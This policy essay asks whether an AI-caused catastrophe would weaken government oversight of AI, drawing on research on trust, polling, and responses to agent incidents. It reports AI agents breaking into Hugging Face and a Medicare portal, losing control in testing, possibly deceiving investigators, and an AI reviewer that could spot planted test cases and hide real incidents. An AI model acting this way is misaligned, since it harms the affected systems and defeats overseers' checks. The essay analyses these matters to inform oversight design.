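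In lecture slides on disasters that triggered policy change, Birkland left out hurricanes because, as far as he could tell, only Andrew in 1992 had influenced state policy as much as the disasters he included. Hurricanes hit the United States in most years, so there must be many hurricanes for each reform. He finds earthquakes more likely to lead to reform, and *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that focusing events work differently in different fields and at different times. Reforms may also be based on the wrong lessons. Birkland (2009) asks whether officials learned the "correct" lessons from September 2001, given how FEMA performed in 2005.

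Whether a reform looks successful also depends on when it is judged. South Korea reformed its disease control after SARS in 2003, and its disease control agency kept building on experience after the H1N1 influenza of 2009. When MERS reached the country's hospitals in 2015, the agency handled it badly. Anyone writing that summer would have concluded that the SARS reforms had failed their next serious test.

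## Would lower trust and capacity mean weaker control of AI?

Distrustful people often want more regulation, so a catastrophe that ruined confidence in politicians could still produce a strict AI law. But the argument's last two steps assume that a distrusted government will control AI less firmly. Those steps are that a catastrophe's damage reaches the bodies that oversee AI, and that weaker oversight then leads to worse outcomes.

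### Why distrustful countries have more rules

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared trust and regulation in up to 57 countries. It measured trust with the World Values Survey, which asks whether most people can be trusted, and regulation partly by the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Countries where people distrusted each other required more steps, and distrust accounted for about a third of the variation. Labour law, price controls and court procedure followed the same pattern. This pattern disappeared among poor countries, some of which were former communist states with little trust and few rules.

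The economists explain the pattern with a simple model. A share α of the population is honest. Dishonest people who go into business harm everybody else, for instance by polluting, and honest ones do not. Voters can let anyone start a business, or they can require an official's permission. Officials cannot tell which applicants are dishonest, so honest officials refuse everyone, while dishonest officials sell permits. Honest applicants won't pay for one. Dishonest applicants pay if their business will earn more than the bribe, which is true of half of them. The share of harmful businesses that get past the rules is therefore

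$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2}$$

or the chance of meeting a dishonest official multiplied by the chance that the bribe is worth paying. If 80 per cent of people are honest, 10 per cent of the harmful businesses get through. If only 20 per cent are honest, 40 per cent do. Yet the mostly dishonest society has more reason to vote for rules, because it has four times as many harmful businesses and without rules all of them would open. As the economists put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse."

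Surveys of individuals give some evidence that distrust of officials does not reduce support for government control, and that distrust of companies increases it. On a ten-point scale of how much responsibility the government should take, people with no confidence in major companies scored 0.20 higher than similar people in the same country. People with no confidence in civil servants scored only 0.03 higher, a difference that chance could explain. In former communist countries, people who distrusted the government were about 3 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy.

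This is a serious objection to the argument about AI. An AI-made epidemic would probably hurt AI companies' reputations at least as much as the government's, and on this evidence voters would ask for stricter control.

However, a difference of 0.2 on a ten-point scale is small, and Aghion and colleagues say their results are consistent with distrust causing regulation but don't prove it. Their model also concerns distrust that parents pass on to children, whereas a catastrophe would change people's trust within a year or two. And the regulations they counted are mostly rigid, such as fixed procedures and price limits. Deciding whether an AI model is safe to release takes judgment, and people who distrust officials may not want to give them much discretion. A distrustful country could end up with a licensing law built around a long checklist, which a dangerous model might pass.

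### Whether people follow the rules

A rule also has to work once it exists. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) estimated infection rates in 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021, adjusted for conditions such as altitude, income and the season. It then tested which of 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society were associated with lower rates. Trust in government accounted for 7.4 per cent of the variation between countries, and trust in other people for 16.5 per cent. If trust was the cause, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13 per cent of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40 per cent.

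Vaccination may be part of the explanation. Among countries rich enough to have plenty of vaccine, those with more trust had vaccinated more people. The researchers also used smartphone data to measure how much people had cut their movements, and they report a link only with lower corruption. Perhaps trust matters more for measures people can easily refuse, such as vaccination, than for those a government can impose, such as closing workplaces.

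The results leave a lot of room for doubt. About 61 per cent of the variation in infections remained unexplained. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some respondents answered after the pandemic had begun and may have trusted their government because it was handling the pandemic well. Trust in government also mattered less than trust in other people, which a catastrophe may not reduce. Eichengreen and colleagues found that epidemics made no difference to whether people had recently helped a stranger, the closest thing they measured to trust in other people.

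Even so, this fits with the work on regulation. Distrust could bring a country more rules and less compliance with them, as in the model, where the society that most wants rules also complies with them least. In the United States, the problem would probably be officials who cannot interpret a safety test and so accept what the company says, rather than bribery. A loss of staff would therefore weaken an AI licensing law, as dishonest officials weaken rules in the model.

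Bollyky and colleagues found no such link for capacity, which weakens the argument. Countries with high scores for pandemic preparedness or health-care capacity did not have fewer infections or a lower death rate among the infected. One reply is that preparedness scores give credit for laboratories and plans that a government may not use well. South Korea prepared by practising a specific task, approving test kits quickly, and did it well in 2020. Preparedness may also have helped governments track the virus. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found that better-prepared countries kept fuller records of infections and deaths. Fuller records did not stop the virus, but an AI testing body exists mainly to find things out, so it most needs this kind of capacity.

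Controlling AI also depends less on public compliance, because a rule about frontier models needs only a handful of companies to follow it, while an infection-control rule needs millions of people. Large enough fines can get those companies to comply even with an unpopular regulator. Public trust would matter more if a model escaped a company's control and anyone could download it, because the government would then be asking millions of users to give it up. It would also matter if companies were sharing information voluntarily, as they mostly do in the United States, because a company gains less from helping an agency when the public doesn't value that agency's approval.

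### What Americans wanted in autumn 2026

Americans in 2026 look much like the distrustful voters in the model. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74 per cent), Republicans (61 per cent) and independents (56 per cent) wanted more. So did 62 per cent of frequent AI users, who would lose most if the government held back an AI model.

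In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 per cent wanted the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026), 73 per cent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

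Americans also have little faith in the politicians who would write the rules. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from late September in which 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 67 per cent in the same poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. In another Reuters/Ipsos poll, covered in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), 57 per cent said the administration did not take AI risks seriously and 54 per cent said the same of Congress, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). In that poll, 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted stricter rules.

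Navigator Research also asked people to pick the three groups they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48 per cent, ahead of a new federal agency like the FDA with 33 per cent. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21 per cent, and 17 per cent trusted none of the listed groups. A testing body that looks independent could benefit from this trust in experts, but the trust may not survive a disaster, since past epidemics lowered people's trust in scientists.

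Most Americans wanted AI regulated before the year's incidents. In August 2025, 68 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*, the share who thought the government did too little to regulate AI was 65 per cent in February and March 2026 and 68 per cent in June and July. Navigator's own figure rose by only six points between December 2025 and October 2026. The share who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose much more, from 7 per cent in December to 11 per cent in August and 21 per cent in October, though this was still far below the 61 per cent who chose the cost of living.

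The incidents probably contributed to this, but other events may have too. Laboratory leaders called publicly for a slowdown in September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned over the danger of extinction, and data centres became an election issue. Polls that question different people each month cannot separate these effects.

Opinion on AI had also not split along party lines in the way opinion on the CDC later did. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, finds the relative lack of polarisation "particularly striking". In the center's summer survey, majorities of both Democrats (80 per cent) and Republicans (58 per cent) thought the government did too little, and the gap between them was no wider than in the spring.

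People agree less about who should be in charge. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, voters split almost evenly between the technology industry (28 per cent), state governments (26 per cent) and Congress (24 per cent), while 11 per cent chose the president. So after a catastrophe, a large majority might support an AI law in principle but be unable to agree on who should enforce it.

### What governments did after the break-ins

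Two incidents in 2026, neither of which killed anyone, are a small test of how governments respond when AI systems do harm. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September Australians learned that another OpenAI agent had got into a data portal of Medicare, their public health insurance system.

In the United States, state officials acted first, using laws that predate modern AI. By early August, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's had directed OpenAI to keep everything connected with the break-in. Pennsylvania took part, according to its attorney general's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The attorneys general of Iowa and Pennsylvania are Republicans. California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served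 a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its way of developing models is a public nuisance, a legal term for interfering with rights that a whole community shares. He wants a court to order the company to change and to surrender any profits from the practices he objects to (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

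The suit shows what a government can learn when it can compel a company to disclose information. According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, and it had told the public about 27. If Bonta is right, OpenAI left out about two thirds of these incidents even though it was publishing reports about its failures.

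The penalties look weaker. The law provides $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000. A court could count violations in other ways and reach a far larger total. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than a fine, but the case could take years, and a consumer-protection law is poorly suited to regulating model testing.

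Congress did much less. It had passed no law regulating AI by early October, and Lange noted in September that the House would be away until November, which left little chance of quick action. According to 商傳媒, the six companies' voluntary accord with the White House included no consequences for companies that broke it.

Australia's national government moved faster. The agent got into the portal in June, but OpenAI did not tell the agency that runs it until September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach on 23 September. The next day his deputy, Richard Marles, said that a taskforce would investigate whether the breach was illegal and whether the law was fit for purpose. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes him calling the impact "relatively minor", since the agent had reached medical statistics but no individual's records.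 By 25 September ministers were considering requiring AI companies to report breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October. By November the government was planning a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach was minor, and the prime minister had disclosed it less than two months earlier.

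These responses favour the rival view, that harm from AI strengthens oversight. They came under the conditions that helped earlier reformers, with the state undamaged and the blame falling mainly on one company. Albanese also seems to have wanted safeguards already, since *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) describes the breach as strengthening a push he was already making.

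But the Australian regulator is still only planned, and the Californian suit has only just begun. The argument is about oversight roughly five years after a catastrophe, and these incidents are less than six months old. They also show that there was little oversight to lose. The Australian agency did not know about the breach until the company reported it three months later, and California had to investigate to find out how many incidents there had been.

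A catastrophe's damage therefore includes the oversight it delays or prevents, as well as any existing oversight it weakens. For example, if an earthquake or a financial crash delayed a working Australian regulator from 2029 to 2034, the country would lose five years of oversight even if no existing jobs were cut.

### Would mass death have the same effect?

A government that loses no staff or revenue can give an AI breach its full attention. After three million deaths, ministers would be dealing with hospitals, borders and a slump. Trust may also not respond to small events. Eichengreen and colleagues found that only large epidemics had a significant effect on it, so two break-ins with no victims could leave trust in government unchanged without showing how an epidemic would affect it.

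The companies would also behave differently. A company risks little by apologising to a parliamentary committee when the damage is minor. After a mass killing, the same apology could become evidence in thousands of lawsuits. But a disaster of that size would also put far more pressure on legislators than the Hugging Face incident did. The mild incidents are therefore poor evidence that a catastrophe would lead to either weaker or stronger control of AI.

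*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The same claim would be much easier to make about an AI-made epidemic. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 per cent of Americans were already concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Voters who had asked for rules and not got them would have reason to blame politicians as well as the company.

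Governments would also have to explain their own conduct. After the Medicare breach, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), officials' emails and text messages revealed delays and worries inside the Australian government. The breach also exposed gaps in the country's cyber defences. Because no one died, this was only an embarrassment. If people had died, messages like these could have damaged trust in the government, as the early mistakes over MERS did in South Korea.

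Blame would also be harder to assign if people had used the AI system as a weapon. Nobody ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face, so OpenAI was the obvious culprit. In the hypothetical attack, the killers are a small group, and the company could reasonably blame them. It could also say, as OpenAI already does, that every laboratory has the same problem. Americans seem ready to accept part of this, since 52 per cent told Quinnipiac they worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent more about autonomous agents. If they blamed the killers most, they might ask for better policing rather than restrictions on releasing models.

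Most people would probably blame both the company and the government. They would then want stricter rules but have less trust in the officials who enforce them, the combination Aghion and colleagues describe. Controls on AI might still provoke less resentment than masks and closures did, because they would fall first on companies that most people already distrust. After an earthquake or a natural epidemic, the state would lose trust and capacity without any new demand for AI rules.

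### How long a loss of trust would last

Whether lower trust weakens control of AI also depends on how much of it has returned when the important decisions arrive. A simple calculation makes the comparison easier. Suppose that trust in the responsible agency falls by 24 points, as the CDC's job rating did between 2019 and 2021, and that half of the remaining loss disappears every *h* years. The loss left after *t* years is then

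$$L(t) = 24 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured *h* for an AI agency.

| Time for half of the loss to disappear | Left after 2 years | Left after 5 years | Time until less than 10 points are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 points | 1 point | 1.3 years |
| 3 years | 15 points | 8 points | 3.8 years |
| 10 years | 21 points | 17 points | 12.6 years |

The one-year row resembles what happened after the Ebola scare of 2014, when the CDC's rating recovered completely within about three years. The ten-year row may be too hopeful for COVID-19, since the rating had not recovered at all by 2024. Real trust also need not return smoothly, and can stay flat for years and then jump when a new government takes office.

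AI has changed a great deal over periods of this length. In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which answered questions. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems for two and a half days. If a 24-point loss of trust had begun when ChatGPT came out, about 10 points of that loss would have remained at the time of the attack under the three-year assumption, and about 19 under the ten-year assumption.

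The hypothetical decision in the fifth year would also be one of many. Assuming that a government has to judge one important new model every six months is cautious, given that American officials restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 alone. At that rate, a government would make two decisions before the loss fell below 10 points if the half-life were one year, seven if it were three years, and 25 if it were ten years.

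A loss of 10 or 20 points would not necessarily defeat a refusal. Support for independent safety standards is 86 per cent, so it could fall by 24 points, to 62 per cent, and still be a clear majority. Confidence in whoever applies the standards has less room to fall, because fewer than half of Americans included even the independent experts among their three choices.

Staff may take longer to replace than trust, and the speed of AI progress matters more for staffing. American public health agencies took about fourteen years to return to their 2008 headcount. An AI testing body that regained its old size in five years would still be behind, because the models it had to test would be far more capable.

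The calculation changes if the catastrophe also slows AI. A pause would have some public support after an AI-made epidemic. In a Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent of Americans already said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent chose slowing down. If development stopped everywhere for three years, 12 of the 24 points would still be missing at the first new decision under the three-year assumption, and 19 under the ten-year one. If development stopped only in the hardest-hit country, its regulators would gain time to recover while companies elsewhere kept building.

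## What could keep oversight working through a catastrophe?

No AI regulator has been through a catastrophe, so the evidence on how to protect one comes from other fields. Disaster agencies keep reserve staff, drug regulators charge fees, parliaments put expiry dates on emergency powers, and researchers have run experiments on how officials should admit what they don't know. These measures have track records in those fields, some discouraging, but most are still proposals for AI.

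### Spare experts

A government can replace lost specialists faster if it has others on call. FEMA fills many of its disaster jobs with reservists who work only when it calls them up. This has supplied people quickly, but there have been too few of them and many have not been fully qualified. In October 2017, after three large hurricanes, 54 per cent of FEMA's deployed staff did not hold its qualification for the jobs they were doing, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. At the start of the 2022 fiscal year, FEMA had 35 per cent fewer disaster staff than its target.

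Another problem with a roster of AI specialists is that most already have demanding jobs. Suppose a government lists 60 people. If 20 work for AI companies with an interest in the findings and 20 have joined the epidemic response, only 20 are left, and other governments may be calling the same people. The European Union has something close to such a list. It appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), and under the AI Act they can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. They would probably be more useful in a crisis if they had practised for one, as South Korea's laboratories did before COVID-19.

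Secondments could provide that practice. Under a 1970 law, American federal agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations for up to four years, but not from private companies. A researcher who had spent two years at CAISI would know its methods and could return in an emergency. But an agency that filled its permanent jobs with borrowed staff could lose them all at once if their home institutions called them back. Secondments would therefore protect CAISI better if it used them to train a reserve than if it used them to fill permanent jobs.

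### Evaluators outside government

Testers outside government can keep working when politicians cut government staff. Several states have begun to plan for independent verification organisations, licensed expert bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set safety criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws. Connecticut can choose up to five such bodies for a pilot. California must be ready to designate them by 2028, but no company there has to hire one. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months.

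Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the California law, while a software trade association said the law would create a separate state regime before national and international standards had settled. States are planning to license AI evaluators, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that nobody has yet set up the criteria or institutions for certifying them.

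Evaluators outside government still need the companies' cooperation. Developers decide who may examine their models and how, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories with privileges like those of employees. That month, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for such work (Johnson, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

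The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows the value and limits of such access. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete records of what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI did not pay for the work but could redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators stand by their conclusions but admit that, while editing the report, they knew it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. Companies would be even warier of doing so after an AI-made epidemic.

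The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. It would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign each company an auditor. The best evidence for not letting the payer choose the auditor comes from credit ratings. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many of the top-rated securities turned out to contain risky mortgages.

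The Federation wants private auditors partly because it expects government agencies to become less independent. It cites the Supreme Court cases *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reading of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president could pressure it too. Companies that had opted in might also opt out after a disaster, when their fees and cooperation would matter most.

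### Money that arrives every year

A regulator that collects fees does not depend on taxpayers for its whole budget. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA to review new medicines, though the FDA still decides whether to approve them. In the 35-day government shutdown of 2018–19, the agency used saved fees to keep reviewing applications it already had, but could not accept new ones that required a fee. Fees gave less protection in 2013, when automatic budget cuts also kept the agency from spending more than $80 million that companies had paid. Congress released the money the next year.

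Fees can give the companies that pay them influence over the regulator. Congress renews the drug fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates with the industry over how fast it will review drugs. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues reported that medicines approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data.

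A fee of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise $50 million a year from a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, five times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. But a catastrophe caused by AI could shrink the companies' revenue, and so the fees, just as the regulator's work increased. Kalkar and colleagues therefore recommend that the law require payment in advance and a sufficient reserve.

| Body | Who pays | What could cut off the money |
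|---|---|---|
| FDA drug reviews | Drug companies, by law | Congress could fail to renew the fees or block their use |
| Board that oversees company auditors (PCAOB) | Public companies and brokers, by law | Congress could abolish the board, as the House voted to do in 2025 |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over the company's content decisions | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | Meta could stop adding money |
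| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Clothing brands that sign | Brands could leave |
| Proposed clearinghouse for AI auditors | AI companies that opt in | Companies could opt out |

Protected funding also fails if the head of the agency does not want the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its budget from the Federal Reserve, so Congress does not vote on it each year. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, whom Trump had appointed, requested no money for the next quarter. Congress can also still cut protected funding, and that July it lowered the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

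Congress can also set money aside years ahead. In 2004 it reserved $5.6 billion to buy treatments and vaccines against biological and similar attacks over the next ten years, though it later moved part of the money to other purposes. A reserve for AI oversight would be far smaller, but it could pay for more testers after a catastrophe while legislators were still debating who was to blame.

### Powers that expire

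An expiry date makes a broad emergency power easier to accept, and legislative votes on renewal let opponents object without abolishing the power. The British Parliament used both in the Coronavirus Act of 2020. Most of the act's temporary powers were set to last two years, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. The government gave up some powers early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022.

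The British example is weak evidence that expiry dates prevent a backlash. Ministers imposed most of the lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law, so the powers that Parliament reviewed every six months were not the ones people resented most. A better test would be to compare American states. If expiry dates and legislative approval prevent a backlash, the states that already had them in 2020 should have passed fewer laws limiting health officials afterwards.

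An expiry date does little if the person using the power can renew it alone. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. In 2019, Congress voted to end the emergency at the southern border, but Trump vetoed the resolution.

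A law on AI passed before any disaster could list the events that would trigger extra government powers, such as deaths traced to a model or a model running outside its developer's control. It could also let courts review each order made under those powers and require the legislature to approve any extension. No experience with AI supports such a law yet, and its drafters could easily pick the wrong triggers.

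Expiry dates can also leave regulators without the powers they need for decisions years later. A power that lapsed two years after the attack would have been gone for three years when the hypothetical company asked to release its new system. Legislators could avoid this by creating a temporary power to stop models in an emergency and a separate, permanent licensing law that they review at intervals.

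### Admitting drawbacks and uncertainty

The best experimental evidence for any of these measures concerns trust. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine, while others read open accounts of its good or bad features. Openness about the bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept it, lowered their trust, and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories.

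Politicians who want a quick result may still prefer to play down bad news. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen calls this a real dilemma but argues that openness builds the trust authorities will need in the next crisis. The experiments are stronger evidence that openness builds trust than that this trust will help in a later crisis, because they measured how people reacted to the messages, not how they behaved in a later emergency.

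Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested what happens when an official's claim turns out to be wrong. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. Half read that it was 60 per cent effective. The others read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40 per cent.

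The two groups trusted the official equally after the announcement, so admitting uncertainty had not reduced trust at that point. Both groups trusted the official less after reading the new figure, but trust fell further among those who had read the confident version. The difference was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. The sample was 71 per cent female, with an average age of 35, and the situation was imaginary.

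Other experiments have mixed results. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review by two Canadian officials, reports that expressing uncertainty numerically, such as with a range, mostly has neutral or positive effects on credibility, but that disagreement among experts tends to lower trust. In one Spanish experiment, people trusted the health ministry less when it admitted uncertainty about a flu outbreak, even when it explained that such uncertainty was normal. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on what happens when officials admit uncertainty repeatedly, as an AI agency would have to do for years after an attack.

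An AI agency could apply these findings by publishing both what it had tested and what it had not. If it said that a model had passed tests for hacking but that nobody had tested whether it could help with pathogens, a later attack with a pathogen would not make the agency look dishonest. However, attackers could learn from such statements where to look, and companies would object to some of them. CAISI would first have to start publishing its research again.

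Another proposal is to hold independent reviews after a crisis and admit mistakes in public, as *Rebuilding trust in public health* recommends for COVID-19. Reviews can improve the next response, but whether they restore trust is less clear, because a party looking for someone to blame could use an agency's admission against it.

### Could AI replace the missing staff?

AI already does much of the reading in investigations that people could not finish alone. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. To read every record during their six days at OpenAI, the three investigators would each have had to read about 72 extremely long records a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents instead. A government that had lost most of its testers could also use AI agents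 this way.

The investigators call those agents "often-unreliable" and, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, could not rule out that the agents had deceived them. OpenAI, the company they were investigating, supplied about $400,000 in free credits for using its models, and Stan reports that the model they used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Without free credits, a single inquiry at that price would use up 4 per cent of CAISI's annual appropriation.

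AI systems are improving fastest at tasks where someone can easily check the result, such as finding a flaw in a program and showing that an attack works. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote in a test, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat with better models. Licensing decisions need both kinds of work. AI could run thousands of hacking tests overnight, but deciding which untested danger matters most is closer to open-ended research.

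Somebody in government also has to know whether the AI tools are working. Regulators can require evaluations but rarely have the expertise to design the criteria or check the automated judges, according to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026). An agency could borrow a method that Kalkar and colleagues suggest for human evaluators, taken from forensic laboratories, and mix planted cases into routine work. Suppose an AI reviewer misses one incident in ten. The chance that it would find all of 20 planted incidents is

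$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

so the test would expose it about 88 per cent of the time. A reviewer that recognised the planted cases could pass and still hide the real ones. Agencies could reduce that risk by comparing reviewers from rival companies, or by running open models on their own computers.

A government may also lose its AI tools when it most needs them, as the NSA did when Anthropic had to switch off Mythos in June. After an AI-made epidemic, officials might have to ban the model their own investigators relied on. So although AI could help a small team do much more, the team would still need enough specialists to plant the test cases, notice a wrong answer and defend a refusal in court.

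### How much protection is too much?

Protecting a regulator from politicians also makes it harder for voters to correct. Kalkar and colleagues think it may be wise to shield the body that licenses AI evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. Japan's nuclear regulator shows the benefit, since it could refuse to let reactors reopen under a government that wanted nuclear power. Yet an insulated agency could keep blocking useful medical systems long after the danger had passed. The American legislators who limited health officials' powers did so because they thought nobody could stop those officials.

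The auditors' board is one compromise. It collects its own fees, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members the president appoints, approves its budget. For AI, legislators could protect the testers' findings and funding while leaving the final decision about a release to an elected official. An official who overruled the testers would have to do so in public.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected defence against AI risks and should become central. One reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a government cannot rely on controlling them. Sewage monitoring, faster vaccine production and well-maintained software would limit the damage from an attack even if every AI tester had resigned. Most of these measures would also help in a natural epidemic.

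Resilience depends on health departments, hospitals and power companies, which a catastrophe would exhaust too. It also offers little protection against an AI system powerful enough to overcome every defence at once. Someone who thinks such a system is likely would put much more effort into specialist oversight. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects the view of AI as an autonomous, potentially superintelligent being and compares it with electricity and the internet.

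The two approaches hardly compete for money, because AI oversight costs so little. They compete more for specialists and politicians' attention, and in one respect each depends on the other. According to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), AI is becoming integral to American power, water and similar systems faster than their operators can guard against the risks. If hospitals and power grids cannot run without a particular model, a regulator will find it very hard to halt its use, however many testers it has kept. The regulator could order a halt if hospitals and grid operators were able to work without the model for a few weeks.
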